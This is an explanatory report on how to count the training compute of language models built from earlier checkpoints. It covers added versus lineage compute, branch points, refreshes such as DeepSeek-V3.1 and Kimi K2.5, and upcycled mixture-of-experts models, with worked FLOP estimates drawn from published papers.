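# Counting the Training Compute of Models Built from Earlier Checkpoints

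## What is being counted when a model starts from an earlier checkpoint?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out in order to train an AI model. Researchers and regulators use it as a rough measure of a model's scale. The count is fairly simple when a developer trains a model in one run from random weights. Many current models start instead from weights that somebody has already trained, sometimes at another company, and then it is unclear how much of the earlier work belongs in the new model's total. In the worked example below, one and the same model has either 5e22 or 1.25e24 operations to its name, a difference of 25 times. (The notation 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros.)

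A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and predicts the next one, and training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text to improve the predictions. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports saving 360 checkpoints while training an open model with 65 billion parameters. Each checkpoint took up more than 100 gigabytes, and a lack of storage had limited uploads to 120 of them. The released version of a model is also a checkpoint, and anyone who has the file can load it and continue training.

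Developers usually start from an earlier checkpoint to save money. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for legal, tax and journalistic work that a team at Thomson Reuters built from Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights. The final training run lasted three weeks, and the paper puts its GPU cost at under USD 450,000. Developing the model cost about USD 40 million in total, most of it for research, infrastructure and experiments that the team expects to reuse. Neither figure covers the original training of Qwen3.5.

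Developers also reuse their own checkpoints. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese models whose developers kept improving the training data during training. At about 6.3 trillion tokens, they switched to a better data mixture and continued from the existing weights instead of starting over.

### The rule of thumb

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a widely used database of AI models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and does not adjust for numerical precision. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, also recommends counting all operations equally.

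For most language models a short formula is enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP. Text used twice in training counts twice. By this rule, Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, took about 1.7e24 FLOP. *ÜberWeb* (2026) gives the same value in a table of such estimates.

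For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters go into the formula. Such a model contains many parallel blocks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones that work on a given token. Trinity Large, in the same table, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. With 17 trillion tokens, it comes to 1.3e24 FLOP, less than the far smaller Qwen3-8B. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 4.1e25. The two Japanese models allow a closer comparison, since both saw the same 10.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. The dense model, which uses all its 8.59 billion parameters for every token, took about 5.4e23 FLOP. The mixture-of-experts model took about 2.4e23, because only 3.83 billion of its 32.14 billion parameters are active.

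The formula also works for later stages of training, though it needs adjusting for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it once to pretraining and again to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning, which takes more compute per token, the model writes its own answers and training then makes the better ones more likely. The paper counts one forward pass for writing the answers, one for running a reference model over them, and the usual training compute. The total is roughly 10 FLOP per parameter for each answer token, compared with 6 per token in pretraining.

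These counts are approximate. The pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used about 8.32 FLOP per parameter per token, nearly 40% more than the formula gives. The main cause was activation checkpointing, which saves memory by calculating intermediate results a second time and is unrelated to saved copies of a model. The Frontier Model Forum would leave this recomputation out of the count because it doesn't make the model more capable. A total for a chain of models should therefore use one method throughout, rather than add a base model's figure from the formula to a continuation's figure from a log of every operation.

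### Three quantities

**Added compute** is the compute a developer uses to train a model after loading the earlier checkpoint. The formula gives this amount when the token count includes only the tokens used in training after that point.

**Lineage compute** is the added compute plus all the compute that produced the inherited weights. Each training run counts once, which matters only when a model has several parents.

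**From-scratch equivalent** is the compute that a model trained from random weights would need to reach the same performance.

A hypothetical chain of three models shows how the first two work. One company trains a 20-billion-parameter base model on about 8.3 trillion tokens, using 1.0e24 FLOP. A second company continues the pretraining on scientific text, using 2e23 FLOP. A third fine-tunes the result as an assistant, using 5e22 FLOP.

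| Model | Added compute (FLOP) | Lineage compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0e24 (all its own, nothing inherited) | 1.0e24 |
| Continuation | 2e23 | 1.2e24 |
| Fine-tuned assistant | 5e22 | 1.25e24 |

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a real chain of this kind. Its coding model began as Kimi K2.5, another downloadable model. The developers continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code, first on shorter and then on longer passages, added a short round of fine-tuning, and finished with reinforcement learning.

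The table omits the from-scratch equivalent because it can't be calculated by adding up the table's entries. Added and lineage compute measure training that took place, whereas the from-scratch equivalent concerns a run that nobody carried out. Estimating it requires training comparison models or knowing from earlier ones how performance grows with compute. For the assistant in the example, it might be 8e23 or 2e24. A fresh run on better-chosen text could reach the same scientific skill with less compute than the chain used if the first company's data had little to do with science. It might need more if the broad first stage made the later stages unusually productive.

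The answer also depends on the skill measured. In the Thomson team's own tests, their further training raised the average over all benchmarks from 73.0 to 78.5 and the score on a benchmark of legal tasks from 70.6 to 85.7, but lowered the coding score from 43.9 to 39.9. Lineage compute still rose, as it does with every training step. The from-scratch equivalent for coding must have fallen, assuming that the drop is real and that more compute would normally help.

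How much compute reuse appears to save depends on what the comparison holds fixed. *μpscaling small models* (2026) widens small trained networks into larger ones, and its main comparison leaves out the compute used to train the base model. The widened networks learned faster than equally wide ones that started from random weights, and an appendix that counts the base model's compute in full still finds a saving. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) makes both comparisons for enlarged mixture-of-experts models. The enlarged model clearly beat one trained from scratch with the same added compute, but when total compute was equal, including inherited compute, the two were mostly level or the enlarged model was slightly ahead. A claim that reuse "saves compute" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether added or total compute was held equal.

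### The branch point

The published compute total for a base model normally covers the whole run up to the released version. If a developer starts a new model from an earlier checkpoint in that run, the new model inherits only the compute used up to that checkpoint, because later training did not affect the copied weights.

This comes up often because of how developers now end their training runs. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. In a common schedule, warmup-stable-decay, it rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and then falls to zero. This decay usually improves performance quickly, but it leaves the model at a poor starting point for further training, because the steps have shrunk to almost nothing and the developer has to raise the learning rate again. Someone planning a long continuation may therefore prefer a checkpoint from just before the decay.

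Suppose the invented base run spent its last 1e23 FLOP on the decay, and the second company obtained the checkpoint from just before it. The released base model still has 1.0e24 FLOP. The continuation inherits 9e23, so its lineage compute is 1.1e24 instead of the 1.2e24 in the table, and the assistant's is 1.15e24. The added compute of both is unchanged. All three models together still took 1.25e24 FLOP of actual work, because the base run included the decay even though the later models do not descend from that branch.

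Liu and colleagues trained their dense model this way. When they wanted a finished checkpoint, they split off a branch and lowered its learning rate to zero, so the main run could continue at the constant rate. Three such branches ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Each decay lasted 100,000 steps, which at their batch size is about 0.21 trillion tokens, or 1.1e22 FLOP. The second branch therefore includes the main run up to about 4.0 trillion tokens and none of the first branch's decay.

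Here the decay accounts for only about 3% of the 6.3 trillion tokens. A branch point in the middle of a run makes a much bigger difference. To choose the data for their second phase, the same team trained eight experimental versions from the checkpoint at 3.8 trillion tokens, each for about 0.21 trillion tokens. The lineage compute of each version is about 2.1e23 FLOP. Counting the whole first phase toward each version would give 3.4e23 FLOP, which is more than 60% too high.

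The latest checkpoint may not be the best one to continue from. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes continuing the pretraining of several open models for an online-shopping platform, with only limited data for the search task. Search performance tended to get worse late in the constant phase, so the researchers tested a few checkpoints and began the decay from the best, which was not the last. They also restored the optimizer state, the record of recent updates that the training software keeps alongside the weights. This doesn't change the count, because the state comes from the same steps as the weights. The steps after the chosen checkpoint are not part of the final model's lineage, although the company spent compute on them.

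A single product can contain two branch points. For Composer 2, the developers trained extra layers, which help the model produce text faster, on top of a checkpoint from the middle of the continued pretraining. The second half of that run contributed substantially to the main model but not to those layers.

Developers seldom say exactly which checkpoint they started from. When they don't, the base model's published compute total is only an upper limit on the compute that the new model inherited from that run.

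### Which number for which question

The from-scratch equivalent would be the natural measure of how capable a model may be, since performance is part of its definition, but nobody can know it in advance. Lineage compute is available much earlier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that developers can estimate training compute from the planned architecture and the amount of data before a run begins. The Frontier Model Forum calls training compute a useful proxy for capability until better measures mature. That seems about right for lineage compute, as long as one keeps in mind cases like Thomson's coding score. Added compute is a poor guide to capability, because it would make the assistant in the example look like a model one-twentieth the size of its own base.

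The measure of resources depends on whose resources one means. The added compute, 5e22 FLOP, is what the third company used for its final training run, while the lineage compute covers all the runs that led to the assistant, whoever did them. Both leave out experiments and abandoned branches. The eight experimental versions of the Japanese model took about 8.7e22 FLOP in total. Before the main run, the team had also tried 13 mixtures of data on a slightly smaller model, at 400 billion tokens each, which adds about 2.4e23 FLOP. Together that is some 60% of what the finished dense model took in pretraining. The share can be larger still at commercial developers, as Epoch AI reports in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. FLOP also do not convert into money at a fixed rate. For that analysis, Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in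 pretraining and only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, so the same number of operations can cost a good deal more in reinforcement learning.

Assigning responsibility requires counting the compute that each company added. Lineage compute doesn't distinguish the firm that trained the base model from the firm that fine-tuned it, since both would appear with at least 1e24 FLOP. Added compute gives the third company 5e22 FLOP, or 4% of the lineage. Lawmakers have to decide whether 4% should make it answerable for the whole model, and this report discusses their thresholds later. Added compute has a loophole. If one company had done both the continuation and the fine-tuning, it would have added 2.5e23 FLOP to the base model, but it could truthfully report 5e22 by measuring from its own intermediate checkpoint. A figure for added compute therefore means little without the name of the checkpoint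 where counting starts.

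## How much compute does a refreshed version of a model add?

A refreshed version is a new release that a developer builds on the same base model as one of its earlier releases. It can add very little compute or a lot. By the rule of thumb, DeepSeek added about 6% to its base model's pretraining compute when it made DeepSeek-V3.1. Moonshot AI roughly doubled the total when it turned Kimi K2 into Kimi K2.5. Both companies used continued pretraining, and almost all of the difference in added compute comes from the number of tokens they trained on.

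### How continued pretraining works

The developer first chooses a checkpoint to start from, which need not be the last one. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports continuing from a "near-end" checkpoint of K2. Outsiders usually have only the released weights, often without the optimizer state. Lacking the optimizer state may not matter much, since *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024) found a negligible difference in accuracy between runs with and without it.

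If the first run ended at a low learning rate, the developer can raise it again over the first steps of the new run (re-warming) and then lower it gradually (re-decaying). A higher rate helps the model learn new material, but it also overwrites more of what the model learned before (forgetting).

To limit forgetting, developers often 'replay' some of the original training data by mixing it into the new data. Repeated tokens count toward compute the same as new ones, so a continuation on 300 billion tokens with 5% replay counts as 300 billion in the formula, although only 285 billion are new. When a developer reports 15 trillion additional tokens, that is the total the model processed, and it may include text the model was already trained on.

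The learning rate does not enter the formula at all. It can still decide whether the added compute improves the model.

### Two controlled studies

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) compared the whole recipe with retraining from scratch. They trained models with 405 million and 9.6 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of mostly English text from 2020. They then continued training them on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection with similar sources, raising the learning rate to its original maximum and then lowering it to a tenth of that. For comparison, they trained new models from scratch on both collections together.

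The table gives the results for the larger model. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

| Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on SlimPajama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile only, 300 billion tokens | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| Pile, then SlimPajama, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Pile, then SlimPajama, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Both from scratch, 600 billion tokens | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

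Training on each block of 300 billion tokens took about 1.7e22 FLOP. Without replay, the continuation doubled the model's lineage compute but did not change its average loss, because the increase in loss on the old text offset the decrease on the new text. With 5% replay, the model's average loss was within 0.02 of that of the model trained from scratch.

A bigger change of data needs more replay. The team also continued training the smaller model on 200 billion tokens of German web text. Its loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56 without replay, but only to 2.33 with 25% replay. With that replay, its average loss over both languages matched that of a model trained from scratch on all the data. Training on SlimPajama one domain at a time gave poor results, and the researchers recommend mixing the domains where possible.

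Ibrahim and colleagues describe their method as matching retraining at a fraction of the compute. This is true of added compute, since updating the larger model took 1.7e22 FLOP and retraining it took 3.5e22. The lineage compute is the same in both cases, because the updated model was trained on 300 billion tokens and then another 300 billion, and the retrained model was trained on all 600 billion from scratch. A developer who already has the old model does save compute by updating it, and the saving grows with each update. Suppose a company receives four batches of 300 billion tokens, one a year. It would train on 1.2 trillion tokens in total if it continued training the same model each time, while retraining from scratch on all the data so far after each batch would take 3 trillion.

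Parmar and colleagues at NVIDIA studied a case closer to a commercial refresh. Their base model had 15 billion parameters and had been trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2e23 FLOP. They wanted to improve it using mostly the same data. The only new source was a set of 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers.

A continuation of 300 billion tokens, about 2.7e22 FLOP, adds just under 4% to the lineage's compute. When the researchers kept the original data mixture, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 48.9 to 51.5. In a second run, they gave more weight to high-quality sources, saved the question-and-answer data for the last part of the run, and tuned the learning rate. The score reached 56.1, almost three times the gain, with the same number of tokens and therefore the same FLOP count.

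Additional tokens helped less and less, with the recipe scoring 55.0 after 100 billion tokens, 56.1 after 300 billion and 56.8 after a trillion. The researchers suspect that repeating the same documents made them less useful. Choosing the documents more carefully for the last phase of the trillion-token run raised the score to 57.9, again for the same compute. The researchers did not train a comparison model from scratch, so the results can't be used to estimate a from-scratch equivalent for any of these versions.

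The two studies disagree about the learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues found that they had to re-warm and re-decay it for the model to adapt well to new data. Parmar and colleagues found that any re-warming lowered accuracy, and they got the best results by starting at the low final rate of the original run and decreasing it further. The most likely reason is that their model, from NVIDIA, had little new material to adapt to, so a higher rate would mostly have disturbed what it had already learned. Their continuation was also only about 4% as long as the original training, while Ibrahim's was equally long.

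The more recent *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes an experiment that continued the pretraining of a smaller Qwen model at three levels of compute and then applied reinforcement learning. It reports that gains from the continued pretraining carried over into reinforcement learning. If that holds generally, a developer may add compute to the base model even when the improvement is hard to see before reinforcement learning.

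### DeepSeek-V3 to V3.1

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) puts pretraining at 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3e24 FLOP.

The company also published its GPU time, which allows a rough check. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours on H800 chips, so the estimate implies about 3.4e14 operations per second per chip. That is 35% of the 16-bit peak that Denain and Wu (2026) give for the H800 in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Epoch AI regards 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the peak is higher, so the true utilisation was lower, but the estimate is clearly about the right size.

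For V3.1, DeepSeek trained the original V3 base checkpoint further on long documents. One phase used passages of up to 32,000 tokens and ran for 630 billion tokens. Another used passages of up to 128,000 tokens and ran for 209 billion. The two phases total 839 billion tokens, or 1.9e23 FLOP by the formula, which is 5.7% of V3's pretraining. A second refresh of the same size would bring the addition to about 11%.

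The formula probably understates the compute for this refresh. In most language models, a component called attention compares each token with the tokens before it, and this work grows with the length of the passage. The formula leaves this work out, which makes little difference for short passages. Epoch AI's more detailed method, which adds up the operations layer by layer, includes a term for passage length.

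DeepSeek's own numbers allow a rough estimate of the error. The company says V3.1's two phases were 10 times and 3.3 times as long as the corresponding V3 phases, which implies about 63 billion tokens for each V3 phase. Training on those 126 billion tokens took 119,000 GPU-hours. Ordinary pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so the long-passage training used about five times as much GPU time per token. Some of the extra time went to additional arithmetic and some may have been due to lower efficiency, but the published totals don't separate the two.

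At the same rate, V3.1's extension would have taken nearly 800,000 GPU-hours, or 28% of V3's total training time. This estimate is probably too high, because V3.1 did three quarters of its extension at the shorter length, while V3 did only half. The refresh added 6% by the usual formula, but probably noticeably more in actual work.

DeepSeek doesn't specify whether "the original V3 base checkpoint", from which V3.1 was built, had already gone through V3's own long-passage phases. If it had, V3.1 inherits another 2.8e22 FLOP by the formula, which is less than 1% of the total.

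### Kimi K2 to K2.5

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and Moonshot AI pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives 2.9e24 FLOP. Moonshot then trained K2.5, which also handles images and video, on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data. Two further stages on longer passages used 500 billion and 200 billion tokens. Together, these three stages added about 3.0e24 FLOP.

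| Model | Active parameters | Tokens in this step | Added compute (FLOP) | Lineage compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 | 3.3e24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37 billion | 0.84 trillion | 1.9e23 | 3.5e24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9e24 | 2.9e24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 15.7 trillion | 3.0e24 | 5.9e24 |

The table leaves out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and V3's own long-context phases. The Kimi figures are also imprecise. In one passage, *Kimi K2.5* gives about 15 trillion tokens as the total for all pretraining stages, but its breakdown by stage gives 15 trillion for the main stage alone. Kimi's announcement of the model has only the approximate figure. K2.5 started from a checkpoint near the end of K2's run, so it inherited slightly less than the full run. None of this changes the conclusion that the refresh used about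 as much compute as the original.

K2.5 also has a vision encoder, which turns images into a form the language model can use. Moonshot began with an existing encoder of about 400 million parameters and trained it on a trillion tokens, using a small language model with about 3 billion active parameters to provide the training signal. Moonshot's report describes this training as taking "very few" FLOP. If every token passed through both networks and only the encoder's weights changed, it would have taken about 1.4e22 FLOP, or half a percent of the main stage's compute.

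K2.5 is in effect a model trained on about 30 trillion tokens, whose developers released a version halfway through. The second half was about as large as the first 15 trillion tokens, which suggests treating it as part of the main training rather than as an update. In that half, Moonshot added pictures, but it also put more weight on code, introduced new text, and capped how often the model saw each source.

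One of Moonshot's experiments suggests that a model trained from scratch on both text and images might have done slightly better than K2.5 for the same total compute. The team trained models on a fixed total of text and image tokens and varied when it added the images. Models trained with a small share of images from the start scored 43.8 on visual reasoning and 45.5 on text knowledge. Models trained on text alone for the first half, and then with a larger share of images, scored 40.7 and 43.9. K2.5's full lineage resembles the second case, since K2 had trained only on text. However, the experiment changed the share of images as well as the timing, and it is weak evidence about a run as long as K2.5's.

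The lineage compute of any model built on K2.5, such as Composer 2, includes at least this 5.9e24 FLOP. Adding up the lineage compute of every model in a family would count the early runs more than once. The total for K2 and K2.5 would be 8.8e24 FLOP, although Moonshot used only about 5.9e24 FLOP to pretrain them.

### Reinforcement learning on an unchanged base

A developer can also refresh a model without more pretraining by going back to the same base model and applying more reinforcement learning. The total compute is calculated the same way as for continued pretraining.

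Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 0.2%, but the method does not limit them to such a small share. At the earlier figure of roughly 10 FLOP per active parameter for each answer token, a model the size of K2.5 would have to generate and train on about 90 billion answer tokens to add 1% to K2's pretraining compute, and about 9 trillion to match it.

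Long answers make such totals easier to reach. K2.5 averages about 25,000 tokens per answer on AIME, a mathematics competition. At that length, 90 billion tokens is 3.6 million answers, and 9 trillion is 360 million. A developer might generate several answers to each problem and go through the problems more than once, so even 360 million answers does not require hundreds of millions of different problems.

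Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train K2.5 to divide a task among subagents, which are copies of a model that work in parallel. This training updates only the model that assigns the work. The subagents' weights stay fixed, so each token they write takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, with no backward pass. Moonshot also used smaller subagents at first to save compute. Counting every token at 10 FLOP per active parameter of K2.5 would therefore greatly overestimate the compute. Whether the subagents' work belongs in training compute depends on the counting rule, but the model could not have learned to coordinate them without it.

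A refresh that leaves the base untouched can improve a model broadly, including in areas the new training didn't cover. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks alone, K2.5's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning in text, rose from 84.7 to 86.4.

### Version numbers and closed models

A release's name doesn't reliably indicate how much compute the release added. The names V3.1 and K2.5 both suggest modest updates, but by the formula V3.1 added about 6% and K2.5 about 100%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, from 2026, may not be a refresh. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, describes it as the first DeepSeek model with a new architecture, trained on text and images together from the start of pretraining. This suggests that it was trained from scratch, though developers can sometimes carry weights over into a new design.

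V4.1 Flash's training compute would also be hard to estimate. According to OpenRouter, the model uses 8 billion parameters when reading input and 16 billion when writing output. The formula takes only one parameter count, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of two unless DeepSeek explains how tokens passed through the model in training.

The parent of a closed model, whose weights are not public, is often unknown. Denain and Wu faced this problem when they estimated the training costs of OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. They left out models that the companies sold without a public release, and thought the omission harmless, partly because those models may have been made by training the public models' bases a little more. This is a reasonable guess by people who know the field well, but they offer no direct evidence for it.

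Outside estimates are usually too coarse to show how much compute a refresh added. When a developer publishes no architecture or token count, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores, by comparing the model with others whose compute is known. A refresh with better data would then appear to have used more compute than it did. NVIDIA's two 300-billion-token continuations would get different estimates, even though they used the same amount of compute.

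The margins of error are also wide. Epoch AI's highest confidence grade allows for an error of up to a factor of three in either direction, and its lowest allows for a factor of about 31. For a model estimated at 3.3e24 FLOP, the highest grade gives a range of 1.1e24 to 9.9e24. Adding 6% to the estimate, or even doubling it, would keep it within that range.

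## What does an upcycled, enlarged or pruned model inherit?

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.5 kept the size of their base models, so the same parameter count applies to every stage of their training. Developers can also change a model's size partway through training by copying parts of it to make a mixture-of-experts model (upcycling), adding or widening layers (enlargement), or cutting parts out (pruning). The final model then has a different number of active parameters from the model that processed the earlier tokens, so multiplying the final number by all the training tokens gives the wrong compute total.

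The remedy is to apply the formula to each stage and add the results:

lineage compute ≈ 6 × (N₁ × D₁ + N₂ × D₂ + …)

N is the number of active parameters in a stage and D is the number of tokens processed in it.

In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) trained a dense model with 3.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They then turned it into a mixture-of-experts model with 18 billion parameters, of which 5.9 billion are active, and trained that on another 500 billion tokens. The staged sum is 6 × (3.7e9 × 1e12 + 5.9e9 × 5e11), or 4.0e22 FLOP. Multiplying the final active size by all 1.5 trillion tokens gives 5.3e22, a third too high, and using all 18 billion parameters instead gives 1.6e23. The team's own layer-by-layer count, which includes attention, is 4.7e22 for the two stages.

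If eight experts all start as copies of one trained layer, the run that trained the layer still counts only once, because copying weights is not training.

### How upcycling works

Each layer of a standard language model consists mainly of attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the weights and do most of the arithmetic.

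To upcycle a dense model, a developer copies each feed-forward network several times, usually eight or more, to form the experts, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The developer then adds a router to each layer that has experts. The router is a very small network, initialized with random weights, that scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the one or two with the highest scores.

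At this point the experts are identical, so the router's choice among them doesn't matter. If the weights that the router gives to the chosen experts add up to one, the new model produces exactly the same output as the old one. This is a safe start, but identical experts are a poor basis for specialisation. They can become different as they receive different tokens, but many developers also vary them deliberately, by adding noise or replacing some of the copied weights with random ones. Finally, developers train the whole model further, with a small penalty that keeps the router from sending too few tokens to some experts.

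An upcycled model's active parameter count depends on how many experts process each token. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) uses models in which the feed-forward network has three times as many weights as attention. With two experts per token, the active count rises from 4 parts (1 attention, 3 feed-forward) to 7 (1 attention, 6 feed-forward), so each token takes 1.75 times as much compute as before. With one expert per token, the active count hardly changes.

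Many newer designs use more, smaller experts, which makes copying harder. He, Khattar and colleagues (2024), in *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, cut the feed-forward network into slices and copied each slice. Their router starts with the same weights for every group of copies, so it picks one copy of each slice and the chosen experts together form the original network. The output is still too small, because the router multiplies each expert's contribution by a small probability. With 64 experts, eight of them active and each an eighth of the original width, the output shrinks to 1/64 of its original size. The team corrected this by multiplying both layers of weights in each expert by 4. Their model squares the values between the two layers, so the output grows by a factor of 4² × 4 = 64.

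NVIDIA has since built this method into its training software, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes. *Marco-MoE* (2026) also slices the dense network and rescales the result to keep the output identical. In other recent methods, the experts differ from one another at the start. *Mamoda2.5* (2026), a model for text and images, builds each of its 128 experts from a random 1,024 of the dense network's 14,336 neurons. By chance, only about one neuron in 13,000 would be left out of every expert. *SPRI* (2026) divides the dense weights among the experts mathematically, because random changes to the weights can damage the knowledge stored in them, and a developer with a small budget can't train long enough to repair it.

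In *MASKerade*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) turn a dense network into a model that works as a mixture of experts, without making copies. They freeze the network and learn several masks, each of which switches off half of its weights. Every token passes through two of these half-networks, so the feed-forward arithmetic is nominally the same as in the dense model. N₂ is about equal to N₁.

### The first results

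Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), where they applied it to T5, an older family of Google language models, and to image classifiers. In most experiments they replaced half of the feed-forward networks with 32 experts each. They treated the dense model's compute as already spent and measured only the extra training, as a percentage of the dense model's training time.

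After 46% and 55% extra training, the upcycled Large and Base versions of T5 scored 1.5 to 2 points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, than their dense counterparts. For one image classifier, a gain of one percentage point took 13% extra training with upcycling and 58% without. Upcycling still comes out ahead if the original dense model's compute is included, because both sides started from the same checkpoint. The totals for the image classifier become 113% and 158%, a proportionally smaller saving.

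The upcycled language model loses its advantage over a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch once the dense model's training compute is counted. Excluding that compute, the upcycled model stayed ahead until each model had used about 120% of the dense model's budget. Including it brings the upcycled model's total to about 220%, while the model trained from scratch reached the same quality with about 120%. The researchers recommend upcycling when the extra budget is below 100% of the dense model's, and suggest that training from scratch may be better above that.

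*OLMoE* (2024) reports a much earlier crossover. Its developers took a dense model with about a billion parameters that had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, gave it eight experts with two active, and trained it on another 610 billion tokens. A model trained from scratch caught up after using only 25% of the dense model's compute budget. By then, upcycling had no advantage even without counting the dense model's compute, and counting it, the upcycled model had used five times as much compute as the one trained from scratch. The developers trained their main model from scratch. They suspected that the upcycled weights were already so well tuned for a dense model that they left little room for exploration. They also disliked having to keep some of the dense model's design choices.

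Ethan He and colleagues tested the method on Nemotron-4 15B, a base model trained on 8 trillion tokens. They trained two upcycled versions on a trillion tokens and compared them with the original dense model trained further on the same data. Parmar and colleagues used the same base model in their continued-pretraining study.

| Model | Compute per token | Validation loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
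| Base model | – | 1.623 | 59.3 |
| Dense continuation | Same as base | 1.377 | 65.3 |
| Upcycled, 64 small experts, 8 active | Same as base | 1.320 | 66.2 |
| Upcycled, 8 full-size experts, 2 active | More than base | 1.306 | 67.6 |

The paper's summary compares MMLU scores of 67.6 and 65.3, but the upcycled model in that comparison used more compute per token. At equal compute, the gain was 0.9 points instead of 2.3. By the rule of thumb, the dense continuation and the first upcycled version each added 9.0e22 FLOP to a base of 7.2e23, so both have a lineage compute of 8.1e23. Including the base's compute adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't change the ranking. The version with two full-size experts added between 9.0e22 and 1.8e23 FLOP, because the second expert doubles the feed-forward compute but not the rest.

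He and colleagues also compared upcycling with training from scratch, using a smaller model with 2 billion parameters. Upcycling gave better results when both methods had a budget of about a tenth of the original pretraining. If the original pretraining had counted toward the upcycled model's budget, matching that budget would have given the model trained from scratch roughly 11 times as much training. The paper leaves open whether upcycling is still worthwhile with larger budgets.

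### Drop-Upcycling

Nakamura and colleagues tried to make upcycled models improve faster during training. They copy the feed-forward network into each expert, then pick half of that expert's internal neurons at random and replace the weights attached to them with random values that have the same mean and spread as the old ones. Each expert therefore keeps a different half of the original network, and any two experts share about a quarter of it.

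The next table gives the results for their largest models, with the average score over 12 Japanese and English tests.

| Model | Tokens in last stage | Compute of last stage (FLOP) | Lineage compute (FLOP) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 3.7B, used as the base | 1,000 billion | 2.70e22 | 2.70e22 | 38.7 |
| Mixture-of-experts, from scratch | 500 billion | 1.98e22 | 1.98e22 | 40.1 |
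| Mixture-of-experts, Drop-Upcycling | 500 billion | 1.98e22 | 4.68e22 | 44.4 |
| Dense 3.7B, trained longer | 2,072 billion | 5.58e22 | 5.58e22 | 41.1 |
| Dense 13B | 805 billion | 7.43e22 | 7.43e22 | 44.5 |

The paper's main claim is that the upcycled model matches the 13-billion-parameter dense model with about a quarter of the training compute, but this leaves out the compute used to train the dense base. Including it raises the figure to 63%, so the saving shrinks from nearly three quarters to just over a third. The comparison may also be unfair to the 13-billion-parameter model. Its learning rate was due to fall gradually over 2,072 billion tokens and was still fairly high at 805 billion, while the upcycled model had finished its schedule. Completing the decay would probably have raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score.

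The longer-trained 3.7B model is a better test. It used more compute than the upcycled model's whole lineage but scored 3.3 points lower. For a developer with a partly trained dense model, switching to Drop-Upcycling looks better than continuing to train the dense model, however the compute is counted.

It is less clear whether upcycling also beats fresh training. With the same added compute, the upcycled model scored 4.3 points higher than the fresh one, and its lead showed no sign of shrinking over 500 billion tokens. If the dense run were also counted, the fresh model would get another 2.70e22 FLOP, enough to train on about 1.2 trillion tokens in total. The researchers did not train such a model. *Beyond Sunk Costs* found that enlarged mixture-of-experts models mostly matched fresh ones at equal total compute.

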